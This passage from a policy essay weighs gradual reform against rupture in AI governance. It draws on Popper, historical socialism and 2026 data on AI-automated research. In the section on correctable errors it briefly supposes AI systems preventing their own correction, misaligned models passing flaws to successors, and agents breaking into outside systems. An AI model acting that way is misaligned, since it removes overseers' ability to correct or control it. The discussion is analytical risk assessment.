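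Coxon's resignation can't explain the remark OpenAI's chief scientist made the day before it. The attack on Hugging Face is a better explanation because it came before both that remark and Amodei's essay, which cites the attack. Executives may prefer to say they were persuaded by evidence rather than by critics, but the attack also gave several companies the same reason to act at once.

Commercial interest may explain why Jensen Huang resisted. But Amodei had just as much to gain from restraining his rivals in the spring as in September, so this motive can't explain why he changed his position when he did. It also doesn't explain why Elon Musk, whose company was trying to catch up, supported a slowdown that Mark Zuckerberg rejected.

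Most likely, the incident set the timing, and the employees' statement and Coxon's resignation made it harder for leaders to stay silent. If so, the events only partly support the prediction that outside threats win concessions. Norway's elite made concessions because it feared revolutionaries, whereas AI executives seem to have been more afraid of their own products.

Acemoglu and Robinson's model is more useful for judging whether the concessions will last. After the pause letter of March 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and Anthropic's safety policy and President Biden's order followed that autumn. Alarm at ChatGPT's sudden success probably caused much of this, including the letter. The order and Anthropic's promise to pause have since been withdrawn, because the presidency and the company kept the power to do so. The elite in the model keeps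 a similar power, and pays only in years when revolution threatens.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness, since nobody can enforce it. Under steady protest, the companies might keep offering audits and short delays without giving outsiders any lasting power, as German elites did with insurance. Norwegian workers kept what parliament had passed before the fear faded, so campaigners who want the audits to survive should try to get them into law while executives are still worried.

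## How the speed of AI changes the argument

Campaigners who want the law to require company audits need legislatures to act while the models keep changing. Socialists had much more time. The Second International demanded an eight-hour day in 1889, and the International Labour Organization adopted a convention setting that limit for industrial work thirty years later, in 1919. The Godesberg programme came sixty years after Bernstein's 1899 book.

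The delay hurt workers badly, but the demand stayed relevant. A law drafted in 1889 would still have helped a mill worker thirty years later, because a twelve-hour shift was still the same problem. Laws about AI, however, can become outdated before they take effect.

### Progress in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded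 at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether models can choose good experiments. For each of eight research problems, a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip. Human experts attempted the same problems with the same agent. A model would count as twice as efficient as the best expert if it needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40.

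The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The newest models were reaching good results much sooner, but final scores still doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

### One law, seven models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's leading model was GPT-3. The act came into force in August 2024, and the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. By that autumn OpenAI had released three more generations, GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6. Counting the intermediate models that Jaffe and Sherburn mention (GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol) makes seven, or about one every nine months.

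The original proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the bill was already 19 months old. They could correct their mistake only because the bill was still unfinished. Other legislatures can be quicker. California's SB 53 took about a year from introduction to taking effect, which is enough time for only one or two new models to appear.

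The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. Any estimate of how far AI will advance during the next such law depends almost entirely on which trend one extends. A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(39/d) over 39 months.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Growth over 39 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 months | TasteVal's final scores | 6 times |
| 5 months | Slow end of the range for recent efficiency | 220 times |
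| 3 months | Central estimate for recent efficiency | 8,200 times |
| 1.7 months | Fast end of the range | 8 million times |

The last three rows extend a trend based on eight tasks and less than a year of models. OpenAI's success rate also can't keep doubling every seven months, as it recently did, because one more doubling would take it to 92 per cent and it can't exceed 100.

Cautious forecasts can also fail. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March a new model was estimated to succeed half the time at 12-hour tasks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecasts "much too conservative". But the test had so few hard tasks left that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety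 plan should therefore work whether progress is fast or slow.

### Errors people can correct

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for gradual reform in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He wanted reformers to tackle the worst existing evils one institution at a time, for example by introducing unemployment insurance, instead of rebuilding society from a single plan. He called the first approach "piecemeal engineering" and the second "utopian engineering".

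Popper's reason was that nobody can foresee all the effects of a reform. If a new insurance scheme goes wrong, the damage is limited, people can see what caused it, and the government can adjust the scheme. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm. Rulers who are fully committed to their plan also tend to silence the complaints that would show it was failing.

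This is a stronger foundation for gradualism than Bernstein's, because it doesn't depend on capitalism's crises becoming milder. But it assumes that society survives each mistake and can act on what it learns. Popper was not writing about AI, but his condition can be put in terms of time. People can correct an error if:

time to notice it + time to agree on a response + time to carry it out < time until the damage is permanent

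Many AI failures pass this test. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. After the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to an earlier OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026).

Other failures can't be reversed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls these "one-way doors", and its examples include runaway automation and the use of AI to make biological weapons.

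| Failure | Can people correct it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot misleads its users | Usually. The company can withdraw it |
| A hiring system discriminates | Partly. Courts can award damages, but some applicants never find out |
| AI agents break into outside systems | Yes, while the damage is small and people can still shut the agents down |
| Someone steals or publishes a dangerous model | No. Nobody can recall every copy |
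| Someone uses a model to create a pandemic | No. Withdrawing the model does not stop the disease |
| Loss of control | Probably not. The system could prevent the correction |

If a badly aligned model helps train its successor, it could pass on its flaws, and people would have to find them before the models became too capable to correct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that securing and monitoring models will matter much more if they can fully build their own successors.

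Slow failures can be permanent too. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes governments that keep moving experts from prevention to the latest crisis while they hand more decisions to AI. Officials would keep their formal authority but eventually understand too little to overrule the system. In Sahoo's simulation, they reach this point in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and 25 to 35 years with them. Those dates follow from the equations he chose, so they are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would undermine the ability to learn from mistakes, which Popper relied on.

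Popper's argument therefore supports gradual reform for failures people can correct, but it offers little guidance on failures where people may not recover from the first serious mistake. It also doesn't clearly count against a halt. Popper objected to changes that were too large to learn from and too hard to undo. A temporary halt to one kind of training is fairly narrow, and companies could resume afterwards, so it resembles his piecemeal measures more than a plan to remake society.

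### Too little time for reform or rupture

Gradualism needs enough time for one reform to make the next easier. Bernstein's evidence from England covered about thirty years. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. If the extrapolation is right, gradualists will have to rely mostly on existing rules, because there will be no time for a second round of reforms.

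Rupture usually takes even longer to organise. German socialists formed a united party in 1875 and took 37 years to win a third of the national vote. Labour began its large nationalisations about 27 years after adopting Clause IV. The United Nations called in 1961 for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not come into force until 1970. Makrehchi doubts that such treaties can keep up with AI, because models spread far more easily than nuclear materials.

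A crisis can speed up political change if people have prepared for it. In March 2011, four days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan, the German government ordered its seven oldest reactors to shut down. But Germans had campaigned against nuclear power since the 1970s, and an earlier government had already passed a law to phase it out. A country could order its own AI companies to stop just as quickly after a disaster. An international halt would be much slower unless governments had already agreed how to check on one another. Taking over the companies would also require people ready to run them.

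Pacing is meant to give reformers time to pass laws and campaigners time to negotiate a halt. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that speed, if a law took 39 months to take effect, the models would improve as much in that time as they used to in 74 months. Returning to the old rate would nearly halve that improvement.

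Restricting one model may do little to slow a company's research as a whole. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. The computing power its researchers used to train and test those models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

### The normal technology view

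Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts based on what models can do miss the slowest part of technological change. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They class AI with electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

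In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly. After another year of rapid progress, they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. For example, AI may help scientists find new drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone improves how regulators run them. The three writers also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, as long as protecting the status quo does not become the goal.

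If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, gradualism again has the conditions it needs. Hospitals, banks and courts would adopt AI at different times, so mistakes would appear in a few places first and regulators could act before others repeated them. Governments could concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

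Substantial evidence supports their view. OpenAI observed in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that machines had passed the popular version of the Turing test and "not much about the world changed". METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and his colleagues had frontier agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. The team called its findings tentative in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

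*TasteVal* is only limited evidence against AI agents speeding up AI research. None of 540 submissions by models contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either. A great deal of useful AI research may therefore not require that kind of originality, and agents that only combine and adapt known methods could still speed it up.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. A more serious problem is that slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on adoption. The 2026 incident involved OpenAI's own research systems, so it did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting AI. A terrorist could also use a stolen model before those institutions adopted AI.

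Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that defenders can use the same models. The incident did little damage, and the companies recovered. Their view is therefore a good argument for gradual reform in the wider economy, where most people encounter AI. It is less reassuring about what could happen inside a frontier company, or about attacks that need to succeed only once.

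### Staff who might refuse to work

Automating research also reduces the leverage of employees who might refuse to do it. In August 2026 OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. When OpenAI surveyed 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 per cent of their team in return for three months' access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but a manager willing to make that trade would have less to fear from a walkout.

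In August, Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work at Anthropic, meaning that it completed most of each task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. In February, the share was less than 1 per cent. The figure is uncertain because it partly depends on Claude's own ratings, but it suggests that a small group of loyal staff could soon keep much of the work going.

For now, agents need human help. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. People also have to check the results. In October OpenAI published a large collection of mathematical work by an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

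OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main limits on progress. The people who choose research directions and judge results could therefore gain bargaining power even as most of their colleagues lose it. But these people are few and tend to be senior. One researcher also told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

Like the Norwegian workers of 1919, AI staff who want a right to object to dangerous work have reason to seek it soon, either in law or in a contract that outsiders can enforce. A promise that rests only on the company's need for its staff will become less reliable as AI agents take over more of their work.

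### Which measurements would settle it

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still developing as earlier technologies did: whether simple trends still predict performance, whether AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, whether audits reduce harm, whether computing power and energy still limit progress, and whether schools, courts and labour markets can adapt within years. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that companies could publish: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee their agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

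The table combines some of these proposals with measurements from other studies.

| Measurement | Result that would favour gradualism | Result that would suggest time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement compared with the past | It stays near METR's 1.9 times or falls | It rises with each new model |
| Share of research that AI leads | It levels off while people still choose the problems | It approaches 100 per cent with little human help |
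| Expert reviews of papers written by agents | Reviewers keep rejecting them | Reviewers regularly accept them |
| Delay between a new ability and its wide use | Years | Months |
| Time needed to find and fix serious faults | Much shorter than the time between models | Longer than the time between models |

These figures will be hard to collect. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies also hold most of the data and decide how much to release.

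The time needed to fix faults bears most directly on Popper's condition, and embedded evaluators could measure it without publishing commercial secrets. For each serious fault, they would record when it first appeared, when someone noticed it and when the company fixed it. A fault that takes three weeks to fix is manageable if new models arrive every nine months. If the fix takes a year, the company may already have used the faulty model to help build the next one.
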